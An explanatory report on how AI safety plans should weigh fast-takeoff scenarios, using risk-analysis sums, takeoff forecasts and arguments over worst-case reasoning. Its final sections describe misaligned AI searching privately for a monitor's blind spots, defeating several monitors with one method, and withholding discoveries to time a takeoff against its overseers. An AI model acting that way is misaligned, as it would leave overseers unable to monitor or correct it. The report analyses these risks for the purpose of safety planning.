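# How AI safety plans should treat catastrophic scenarios of differing probability

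## What it means for a safety plan to withstand a scenario

A safety plan is a stated course of action by which a company, a government or a research field hopes to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Whether it works depends partly on how AI develops, which nobody knows in advance. For example, a developer may plan to release each system and repair its faults before building the next. That could work if AI improves steadily over twenty years, but the developer will have no time for repairs if AI systems start to improve themselves and surpass their developers' abilities within a few weeks. The same plan can therefore be sound in the most likely future and disastrous in a less likely one, and anyone who judges it has to decide how much the less likely future should count. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they tried to judge nuclear reactors by listing possible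 accidents, and some of their methods also apply to AI.

Much of the argument about AI concerns the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. This report calls a takeoff fast if it lasts about a year or less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead measure takeoff from when AI first comes near human level, and call it fast if it lasts months, weeks or days and slow if it lasts years or decades. Estimates of the probability of a fast takeoff differ widely. Those between roughly 5 and 50 percent are awkward for planning, because they make the scenario too likely to dismiss but not likely enough to be the main expectation. This report calls a scenario in that range *moderately probable*.

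### A dispute over OpenAI's plan

In the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed how the company would approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He proposed releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each, so that society could adjust gradually and face fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. But he also wrote that AGI able to speed up its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and he expected the final stages to go quickly even after a slow start. For a fast takeoff, he mentioned coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures.

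In a thread about the essay on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, one commenter complained that Altman was not taking two possibilities seriously (*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023). One was that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) might be harder than an engineering problem that can be solved by practicing on weaker systems. The other was that an AGI might "tip over into fast takeoff for inscrutable internal reasons". A user called DragonGod replied that someone could know the arguments for a very abrupt takeoff well, as DragonGod did, and still find it grossly implausible. Those arguments come chiefly from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues, roughly, that an AI that becomes expert at reprogramming itself can quickly make large gains. DragonGod saw nothing wrong with spending most of one's effort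 on the threats one considers most probable. Another commenter put the probability of fast takeoff at 1 to 5 percent and agreed that most effort should go to slow takeoff.

Neither side convinced the other. The critic denied having said that only the ignorant could doubt a fast takeoff, and complained instead that Altman had offered a rosy picture without answering the worry. Someone in the same thread on the OpenAI essay objected that Altman was not irrational for declining to base his decisions on a fast takeoff. The critic replied that he was irrational if he had not engaged with the arguments.

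Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had commented on Altman's draft, made a similar charge in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (Soares, 2023). He wrote that Altman had reworded sentences to allow for more points of view without engaging enough to change his own probabilities. Soares also doubted that continuously releasing weak systems would do much to slow or smooth a "foom", the forum's slang for an abrupt takeoff. DragonGod's reply concerned only how likely a fast takeoff is, so someone could accept it in full and still share Soares's doubt about how the plan would fare in one.

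### Three questions

The participants were arguing about three questions at once: what a plan must survive before a developer may act on it, where the next unit of effort should go, and whether every company and researcher must cover a given scenario or it is enough that the field as a whole does. DragonGod's principle concerns where effort should go, but the critic was asking whether OpenAI's plan was acceptable. One can consistently hold that most researchers should work on slow takeoff and that OpenAI should not proceed on a plan that would fail in a fast takeoff.

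A plan that works only in the most likely scenario may still be unacceptable. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Oxford note, imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as though it will stay quiet, since the experts find that credible too. This is irresponsible, even though the volcano probably will stay quiet. Ord is writing about when AI will transform the world, but his reasoning also applies to how fast takeoff will be. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, which implies a 28 percent chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. On this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning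 for the wrong one.

DragonGod could fairly reply that an abrupt takeoff is much less likely than Ord's eruption. It is hard to say how small a probability must be before a planner may drop a scenario, but one modest requirement applies at any probability. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that people who ignored a rare failure have sometimes defended themselves after the disaster by saying it was too unlikely to consider. She argues that ignoring a rare but grave event should be a serious decision, and at least an explicit one. This requirement is the most defensible part of the critic's case. Altman would have to give reasons, but he could still reach DragonGod's conclusion.

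Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach nearly the opposite view from DragonGod about where to put effort, though they don't claim that a fast takeoff is more likely. They argue that in a slow takeoff, researchers will learn what sort of system they have to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public alarm might also lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. A fast takeoff leaves no time for either, so most safety work will have been done beforehand, and each additional piece of it should make a larger difference. They therefore conclude that safety research today should concentrate on fast takeoff.

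The argument holds only if early work on a fast takeoff can help. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that research done now may not apply to the kind of AI that is eventually built. If most of it does not apply, the scarcity of work on fast takeoff is no reason to add to it. They also limit their advice to technical research. Someone choosing a broader strategy should not simply assume a fast takeoff, because the choice may itself make one more or less likely.

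Dividing the work by scenario seems to suit researchers better than developers. DragonGod was glad for people who believed in an abrupt takeoff to work on it, for the sake of a variety of views, but declined to join them. If one researcher studies slow takeoff and another studies fast takeoff, the field has both sets of results. But if OpenAI's own system took off quickly, a precaution devised elsewhere would help only if OpenAI had adopted it. One participant in the thread also remarked that AI companies have bad incentives on safety, which is a reason not to let a company's own estimate of the odds decide what it may neglect. Some precautions are still beyond any single company, since a rival may go on where it stops. In a later post, OpenAI undertook to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (scaling means building more powerful systems with more computing power) and said that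 broader interventions were also required.

### Total risk

A planner comparing a likely mild danger with an unlikely severe one needs to keep each danger's probability separate from its severity, which the LessWrong thread tended to merge. Risk analysts have a standard way to do this. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define a risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each entry in the list is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage.

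A *scenario* is one way the future could go, specified well enough to ask whether a plan works in it. "AI turns out badly" is too vague, but "AI takes over AI research and far exceeds human experts four months later" is specific enough. Even that covers countless variants, just as "pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of every size. Kaplan and Garrick therefore treat scenarios as categories, and require that no event fall into two of them. In response to the objection that any such list must be incomplete, they add a category called "other" for everything the analysts have not thought of, and give it a probability like the rest. This keeps planners from treating the unlisted possibilities as impossible, though they still don't know what those possibilities are.

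The probabilities are degrees of belief, because there is no record of past takeoffs from which to compute a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick explain such probabilities by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded.

For AI safety plans the damage of interest is a catastrophe, so the third entry in the triplet can be the plan's chance of failing to prevent one. The *conditional failure probability*, *f*, is the chance that the plan ends in catastrophe if the given scenario occurs. By the rule of probability that Paté-Cornell puts at the base of all such calculations, the chance that two events both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. The chance that a scenario occurs and the plan then fails is therefore *p*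 × *f*, where *p* is the probability of the scenario. Because the scenarios exclude one another and between them cover everything, these products add up to the plan's *total risk*:

total risk = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

Estimating *f* can be as hard as estimating *p*. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), objected that the arguments for advancing quickly today require many things to go right later, such as companies becoming cautious as the stakes rise and governments responding sensibly to a crisis. Probabilities also multiply within a scenario. If a plan needs three such conditions, and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 73 percent.

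An invented example shows how the sum behaves. Suppose that a developer's plan relies on finding and correcting mistakes, and that takeoff can be slow, middling or fast, with these values:

| Scenario | Probability (*p*) | Conditional failure probability (*f*) | Contribution to total risk (*p* × *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| Middling takeoff | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
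| Fast takeoff | 10% | 90% | 9 points |
| All scenarios | 100% | | 16.5 points |

The total risk is 16.5 percent, and the least likely scenario accounts for 9 percentage points of that, more than the other two together. A developer who considered only slow takeoff would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, less than a third of the total.

The lower odds from LessWrong weaken the effect but don't remove it. If the probability of fast takeoff is cut to 5 percent and the difference goes to slow takeoff, the fast scenario still accounts for over a third of a total risk of 12.25 percent. At 1 percent, it accounts for about a tenth. The commenter may have meant something more abrupt than a year-long takeoff, in which case their probability for the broader category would be higher. A scenario's low probability is little reason to dismiss it until someone has also estimated how badly the plan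 would do in it.

### What the sum leaves open

The developer in the example should prioritize work by how much it would reduce total risk, which may not mean giving most of its attention to fast takeoff. A precaution against failure in a fast takeoff could reduce total risk by at most 9 points, and may reduce it by far less. Suppose that a year's work would cut the plan's failure probability in a fast takeoff from 90 to 80 percent, lowering total risk by 1 point. If the same work on slow takeoff would cut failure there from 5 to 3 percent, total risk would fall by 1.4 points, and the developer would do better to work on slow takeoff, even though that scenario contributes least to total risk. Fast takeoff would be the better choice if a precaution could cut failure there to 50 percent, because that would lower total risk by 4 points, more than the whole contribution of slow takeoff.

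A precaution against one scenario can also increase the risk in another. If a precaution removed a point of risk in a fast takeoff but delayed useful safety work, raising the chance of failure in a slow takeoff from 5 to 7 percent, total risk would rise by 0.4 points. The probabilities of the scenarios may also change, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned. If the developer could shift 5 points of probability from fast to slow takeoff, total risk would fall by 4.25 points, even though the plan would be no more likely to survive a fast takeoff.

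*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, makes a related distinction for the arrival date of advanced AI. It separates the probability of a scenario from the "leverage" of work within it, meaning the good that a given strategy would do if the scenario occurred. The note estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research were fully automated by 2035 than if it were fully automated by 2027. At the upper end, a person able to cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. They would still have to weigh the two cases by their likelihood. The note suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once may do most good by preparing for the earlier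 date, while funders, who need time to spend large sums well, may do more by preparing for the later one.

The sum also does not determine whether a plan is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to probability times consequence, because the product makes a rare severe accident look the same as a common mild one. The objection has less force here, where every line of the table concerns a catastrophe, but catastrophes differ in size, and a single total still doesn't show which scenarios are most dangerous. Suppose two regulators accept every number in the table. The first allows any plan whose total risk is below 20 percent, an invented and very lenient threshold, and the developer's plan passes. The second requires a *robust* plan, one that performs acceptably in every scenario on a stated list, and counts a conditional failure probability above 50 percent as unacceptable.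 The plan fails this second standard solely because of the fast takeoff scenario.

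## How likely a fast takeoff is judged to be

The 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff in that example was only an illustration. Forecasters' estimates of the real chance range from about 20 to 60 percent, and much of the difference comes from how they define "fast". They mostly agree that a fast takeoff would happen through AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.

### How AI could speed up its own development

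*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill at Forethought, uses the term *intelligence explosion* for a rapid increase in AI capabilities that could begin once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems themselves. In the classic version, AI improves AI software. Better software needs no new chips, so a company could repeat this process many times on hardware it already owns.

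Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software lets a company run twice as many of them, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling takes more work than the last because the easier ideas have already been found. If it takes less than twice as much work, it arrives sooner than the last one did and progress accelerates, but if it takes more than twice as much, each doubling is slower than the one before.

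The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on *b*, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. If the first doubling takes four months and *b* is 0.7, five doublings take 11 months and ten take 13. If *b* is 1.2, five doublings take two and a half years and ten take almost nine. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how much AI algorithms have improved so far in response to research effort, and concluded that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns.

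Research also requires experiments, which need computing power. A company that has automated all its programming can write the code for an experiment almost at once, but it still has a limited number of chips to run it on. Faster programming then helps less and less, and the company gains more by choosing better experiments. Forecasters include this in *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

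In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland said that a fast intelligence explosion would probably come from research taste. The most important number is therefore how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general capabilities grow, which he said essentially nobody had studied in public. Later the same month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) drew on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. However, the evaluation used tasks with answers that could be checked, and much real research has no such answers.

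Training time is another constraint. Eth and Davidson point out that training an AI system from scratch takes months, and a better algorithm is of little use until a system is trained with it. They found possible ways around this delay and the cost of experiments that might still allow a runaway loop. When Lifland and colleagues added training runs to their forecasting model in August 2026, the forecast takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

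### What counts as fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, wrote that a fast takeoff takes "minutes, hours, or days". Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of AI reaching superintelligence in weeks or less once its self-improvement became self-sustaining. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes both and defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks, and a slow one as months to years. A six-month takeoff is therefore slow by Luuk's definition but would count as fast under a one-year cut-off.

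Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson concentrated on the period before AI reaches human level, because he thought people disagreed most about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This takeoff would last up to about four years if counted from the 20 percent mark, but at most one year if counted from human-level AI, as Bostrom does. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, uses "takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research. His median estimate is that this will happen by the end of 2028,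 which leaves open how long the next stage would last.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, avoids some of this confusion by defining milestones. An *automated coder* can replace a company's entire programming staff. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the company's AI research, with research taste that matches the best human researcher's. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A *superintelligence* exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

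If takeoff means the period from the automation of AI research to AI that far exceeds human experts, it begins at about the superhuman researcher and ends somewhere between the last two milestones. Most of the project's published durations begin earlier, at the automated coder. If AI gets from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, it also gets there from superhuman researcher within a year, so the project's probabilities for the longer period are minimums for the shorter one.

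This group also uses a figure of 1.5 years, though not as a forecast. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI developing at full speed takes that long to go from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. They offer the number "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Even if the figure were a forecast, it wouldn't settle whether takeoff is fast, because several of the 18 months might pass before AI takes over research from people, and more time might pass at the other end before AI goes from matching the top experts to far exceeding them.

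### Published probabilities

The AI Futures Project runs its model many times, drawing uncertain quantities such as the growth of computing power from a range of values. With Lifland's ranges from December 2025, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year in 26 percent of runs, and in less than three years in 43 percent. He then used his judgement to raise these figures to 30 and 60 percent. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up a takeoff, especially one lasting more than a year. It also leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour will switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland expected that correcting the model's unknown mistakes would make the forecast takeoff slower, but he thought these omissions mattered more.

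The same group had published a more aggressive forecast eight months earlier, alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. That *Takeoff Forecast* described AI capabilities improving vastly over months to years, mainly because of better software. In its model, each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research took about 30 percent less time than the last. In the median case of the December model, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. The doublings sped up in 38 percent of runs, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as much as in the older model. Growth in computing power can still make takeoff fast when better taste alone would not.

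The group attributed the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to its new way of estimating the loop, in particular how quickly AI's research taste improves. A forecast that can change this much when the method changes deserves wide error bars. The group itself says that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when it will begin. He also thought that, at this stage, disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular number in the model.

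Lifland's 30 percent predates the August 2026 changes to the model. Adding training runs lengthened the modeled takeoff, while new evidence on research taste shortened it. Lifland and Kokotajlo still expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Their co-author Brendan Halstead also accounts for the automation of hardware research by capping the length of takeoff in most of his runs. But he gives a 25 percent chance that unforeseen sequential steps will prevent AI from advancing from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI in less than six months. This possibility makes a takeoff of weeks less likely but doesn't rule out one of eight or ten months.

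Forethought's main estimate concerns how much AI would progress once it had fully automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into one at about 20 percent.

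The probability of a fast takeoff implied by these numbers depends on how much progress separates AI that automates research from AI that far exceeds human experts. The chance is about 60 percent if the gap equals three years of recent progress, and about 20 percent if it equals ten. Someone who accepted every number in the paper could therefore consider a fast takeoff either more likely than not or fairly unlikely. One author also acknowledged, in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, that their uncertainty about how far software can ultimately improve was much larger than the simulations allowed for. A wider range would give more probability to very dramatic intelligence explosions.

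| Estimate | What must happen | Probability | Between 5 and 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's settings | Automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | Yes |
| Lifland's own judgement | The same | 30% | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's settings | Automated coder to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | Yes |
| Lifland's own judgement | The same | 60% | No, higher |
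| Davidson and Houlden | Over 3 years of progress in under 1 year | About 60% | No, higher |
| Davidson and Houlden | Over 10 years of progress in under 1 year | About 20% | Yes |

Neither of the 60 percent figures is a direct estimate of a fast takeoff, because one allows up to three years and the other requires only a tripling of the recent pace. The figures closest to a one-year takeoff all lie between 20 and 30 percent, which makes it moderately probable. But they come from two small groups of researchers who know each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more cautious and treats a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at current rates, and a dramatic acceleration as plausible before 2030.

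Planners need to check a forecast's assumptions before using it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues stated that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. If a planner accepts a 30 percent chance of fast takeoff on that assumption, and sees a 25 percent chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent one, the overall chance is 22.5 percent. But for judging a plan that depends on such a slowdown, 30 percent is the better starting point, because starting from 22.5 percent would count the slowdown twice.

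A fast takeoff may also be more likely to come early, when developers and governments have had less time to prepare. Among the December model's runs in which AI surpassed human programmers in 2027, 35 percent had doublings that sped up more sharply than in the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share in all runs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this was right. If takeoff comes later, companies will have far more chips when it starts, which could make it extremely fast.

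### Signs of acceleration so far

AI already does a good deal of AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank in Washington, reported in a 2026 review of the evidence that Anthropic's models now do significantly better than humans, within a fixed time, at speeding up the training of an AI model. On an open problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. The length of the programming tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, doubles about every seven months according to IFP. Kokotajlo put the more recent doubling time at about four months.

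These results show that AI is getting better at research tasks, but not that AI progress is getting faster. IFP found the evidence for a speed-up divided. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models began a new and steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI found no recent speed-up in its independent measurements as of August 2026. The cause of any speed-up is also uncertain. Kokotajlo thought the faster gains since 2024 probably came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He expected these gains to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used in training. He considered it plausible, though not likely, that the faster gains were instead the upturn that theory predicts a year or two before AI outperforms humans at tasks of any length.

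Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming differ widely. A study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated a factor of about 4, and Kokotajlo estimated 2. He assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months and that programming is fully automated when the factor reaches 20. On those numbers, full automation would take about 21 months from August 2026. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add only about a year.

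METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date, but treats programming and research taste as a single skill. It therefore forecasts when AI will take over research, and takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research, according to an index the company published in September 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are consistent, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times, as long as computing power didn't run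 short. Most of the acceleration would come when AI did nearly all of the work.

For the same reason, two papers from September 2026 that seem to disagree may both be right. In one, Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others warn of an intelligence explosion. A loop that is weak while people still do much of the research could become much stronger once they do almost none, or it could stay weak. IFP thinks fully automated research might only sustain the present rate of progress, or that a shortage of data might slow progress. AI might also improve mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and much less at messier ones.

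### The time that tests take

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that intelligence can't shorten the time it takes to test an idea. A cleverer scientist wastes fewer experiments, but a cell culture grows no faster for her than for anyone else. Luuk models this with a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β an agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *r* of the available ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

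β + (1 − β)*r*

If one idea in ten would work, an agent with a β of 0.9 has a 91 percent chance of success and an agent with a β of 0.1 has a 19 percent chance, so the better agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed 9, the ratio of their β values. In Luuk's simulations of these two agents, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times as fast, as in software.

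The ceiling follows from the assumptions, since β can't exceed 1 and so nobody can be more than ten times as fast as ordinary researchers if their β is 0.1. Luuk also compared the better agent with a much weaker one, which raised the ceiling to 100, and the advantage reached 55. Someone who thinks human researchers pick their experiments badly can therefore accept the argument and still expect a large speed-up. The simulations compare agents of fixed ability, whereas the dispute about takeoff is over AI that keeps improving. Luuk says the simulations are not an empirical model of real AI systems and leave out how new discoveries build on earlier ones.

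Luuk's argument against a fast takeoff is strongest when the takeoff requires AI to quickly invent new physical technology, such as the molecular machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have written about. Luuk grants an exception for purely digital work, where tests can be fast and run in parallel. Most AI research is of this kind. Its slowest tests are large training runs, which take months, while a new drug or material may need years. A planner who accepts Luuk's reasoning has grounds to doubt that AI could remake the physical world within two weeks, but little reason to lower a 30 percent estimate for a takeoff that lasts most of a year.

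## Choosing which scenarios to prepare for

A planner who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 25 percent still has to decide how much work to do on that scenario. Some people in AI safety set the percentage aside and plan as if whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Several arguments support this *worst-case reasoning*, and they justify quite different things.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

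In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris listed six of these arguments. He had just noticed that he was confusing two of them.

When an adversary is looking for flaws in a system, developers should want a strong argument that the system has no exploitable flaw at all. Suppose ten clever people check every action proposed by a misaligned AI (one with unintended goals). The AI needs only one harmful action that all ten will miss, and Shlegeris thinks it will probably find one. It doesn't help that nearly all of its possible actions are harmless, because the AI isn't choosing at random.

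Things can also go badly without an adversary if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Training an AI amounts to searching a vast space of possible systems, and Hubinger and colleagues have argued that more paths lead to a deceptive system than to a reliably aligned one. If so, developers will probably get a deceptive system. But this depends on the proportions, because if half of the systems that training might find were aligned, developers would have a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one.

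Shlegeris credits another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, with a simpler reason for pessimism, which is that people are usually too optimistic about their plans. A developer who accepts this should raise the estimated chance of failure in every scenario, but the argument doesn't justify raising it to 100 percent or singling out fast takeoff.

People can also work on bad cases without expecting them. Cryptographers design codes as if someone were reading every message, though usually nobody is. A code that is safe under that assumption is also safe under milder ones, so the pessimistic assumption is useful as long as the problem can still be solved. If no such code exists, the cryptographers learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out some other way.

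Two more of Shlegeris's reasons concern where effort does the most good. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may achieve more by working on the harder cases, where the outcome is in doubt. When many unlikely failures could each cause a disaster, it may also be worth some people's time to eliminate them one by one. His example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the data. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he guesses that about 100 other dangers are just as plausible.

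Mary Phuong, who made suggestions on the essay, proposed separating arguments about when to believe that things will go badly from arguments about when to work on the cases in which they do. DragonGod's objection on LessWrong that a very abrupt takeoff is grossly implausible concerns the first question, so it is a relevant reply to someone who expects such a takeoff. Someone who works on the scenario because few others do, or because a safeguard that survives it might also survive slower takeoffs, can agree that an abrupt takeoff is unlikely.

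### Flaws that an adversary will find

Yudkowsky has long urged AI researchers to adopt what the computer security expert Bruce Schneier called the *security mindset*. LessWrong's page on the term quotes Schneier's description of security professionals who can't walk into a store without noticing how they might shoplift. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky explained why such people worry about very rare flaws. In his example, a program accepts a kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one.

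The same difference affects the value of a safeguard. Suppose a monitor catches all but one in a million of an AI's harmful actions. If a well-meaning AI makes 1,000 harmful mistakes a year, the chance that the monitor misses any of them is about 0.1 percent. A misaligned AI that can work out which action the monitor misses will take that action. Improving the monitor so that it misses only one in ten million would cut the yearly risk from accidents to 0.01 percent, but it might barely reduce the risk from the misaligned AI.

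This is where Shlegeris went wrong. Stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains most AI models by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, is not aimed at producing dangerous systems. The risk during training therefore depends on how common dangerous systems are among those it could produce, and a method that made them half as common would roughly halve the risk. But once a misaligned AI exists, blocking half of the strategies it could use to get past its developers achieves little, because it can use the other half.

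Adding more safeguards may also help less than it seems to. If three monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent will get past all three. But an adversary may find one method that defeats all three. In the dialogue, a character proposes to protect a password file by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. A security professional answers that even seven hidden keys would add little, since an attacker who has read the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. She prefers a system that stores only a scrambled form of the passwords that can't be turned back into them, so the system stays secure even if the attacker reads the file.

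Accidents and adversaries differ less when the adversary has to search in the open. If a misaligned AI can find the monitor's blind spot only by trying one harmful action after another, the monitor will almost certainly catch it first, so the blind spot's rarity protects developers. Rarity gives no protection when the AI can search privately, for example by studying the monitor's code. An AI that far exceeds human experts would be better at searching privately, so developers have less reason to rely on rarity late in a takeoff than early on.

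### Whether anything selects the speed of takeoff

The speed of takeoff depends on how hard the next improvements in AI are to find, how many chips companies have, and what developers decide to do. None of these is aimed at making a particular safety plan fail, so planners should weight a fast takeoff by its probability, as they would an accident. But during a fast takeoff, a misaligned AI may well be looking for flaws in the plan, so planners can't dismiss a flaw just because it is rare.

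In the sum for total risk, worst-case reasoning therefore applies to part of the conditional failure probability, *f*, but not to the scenario's probability, *p*. Suppose that half of all fast takeoffs would involve a misaligned AI, and that such an AI would nearly always find a flaw it could use. The plan would then fail in about half of fast takeoffs, or slightly more with accidents included. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10 percent, this adds about 5 percentage points to total risk, whereas someone who assumed the worst at every step would put the chance of catastrophe at 100 percent.

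In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security professional says that the danger comes less from hostility than from optimization, meaning any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes. AI companies optimize in this sense when they search hard for whatever improves AI fastest. They might find a route to rapid self-improvement even if very few lines of research lead to one, so the chance of a fast takeoff could be much higher than the share of research paths that lead to it. However, the AI Futures Project's forecasts already assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who raised the forecast probability of a fast takeoff for this reason would be counting the companies' efforts twice.

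The other, more serious complication is that once AI does most of the research, a misaligned AI could influence the speed itself. It could withhold discoveries until its overseers had little time left to respond, and then it really would be choosing the speed to defeat the plan. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AI running the research is misaligned, and that the chance of a fast takeoff is 30 percent if it is misaligned and 5 percent if it isn't. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is still 10 percent, but 60 percent of fast takeoffs would involve a misaligned AI, compared with 20 percent if speed and alignment were unrelated. A planner who assumed they were unrelated would greatly underestimate *f*.

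Adversaries can matter in a slow takeoff too. Shlegeris gives less weight than Yudkowsky to very abrupt takeoffs, and thinks a dangerous AI would probably just wait until its developers connected it to the internet. But a faster takeoff makes the adversary harder to contain. Forethought's note on short timelines points out that the most promising ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these will work less well if each new model is far more capable than the last.

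Yudkowsky describes suggesting that developers measure how fast an AI is improving, in case it makes a breakthrough while running overnight. When the person he was talking to thought such rapid progress was unlikely, Yudkowsky answered that developers shouldn't have to guess the speed, because their code should do no harm at any speed. He wanted the AI to stop automatically once it had improved by more than a set amount, and to stay stopped until a programmer had checked it. He also wanted it to use new abilities only after an operator had approved them, so that safety wouldn't depend on someone objecting in time.

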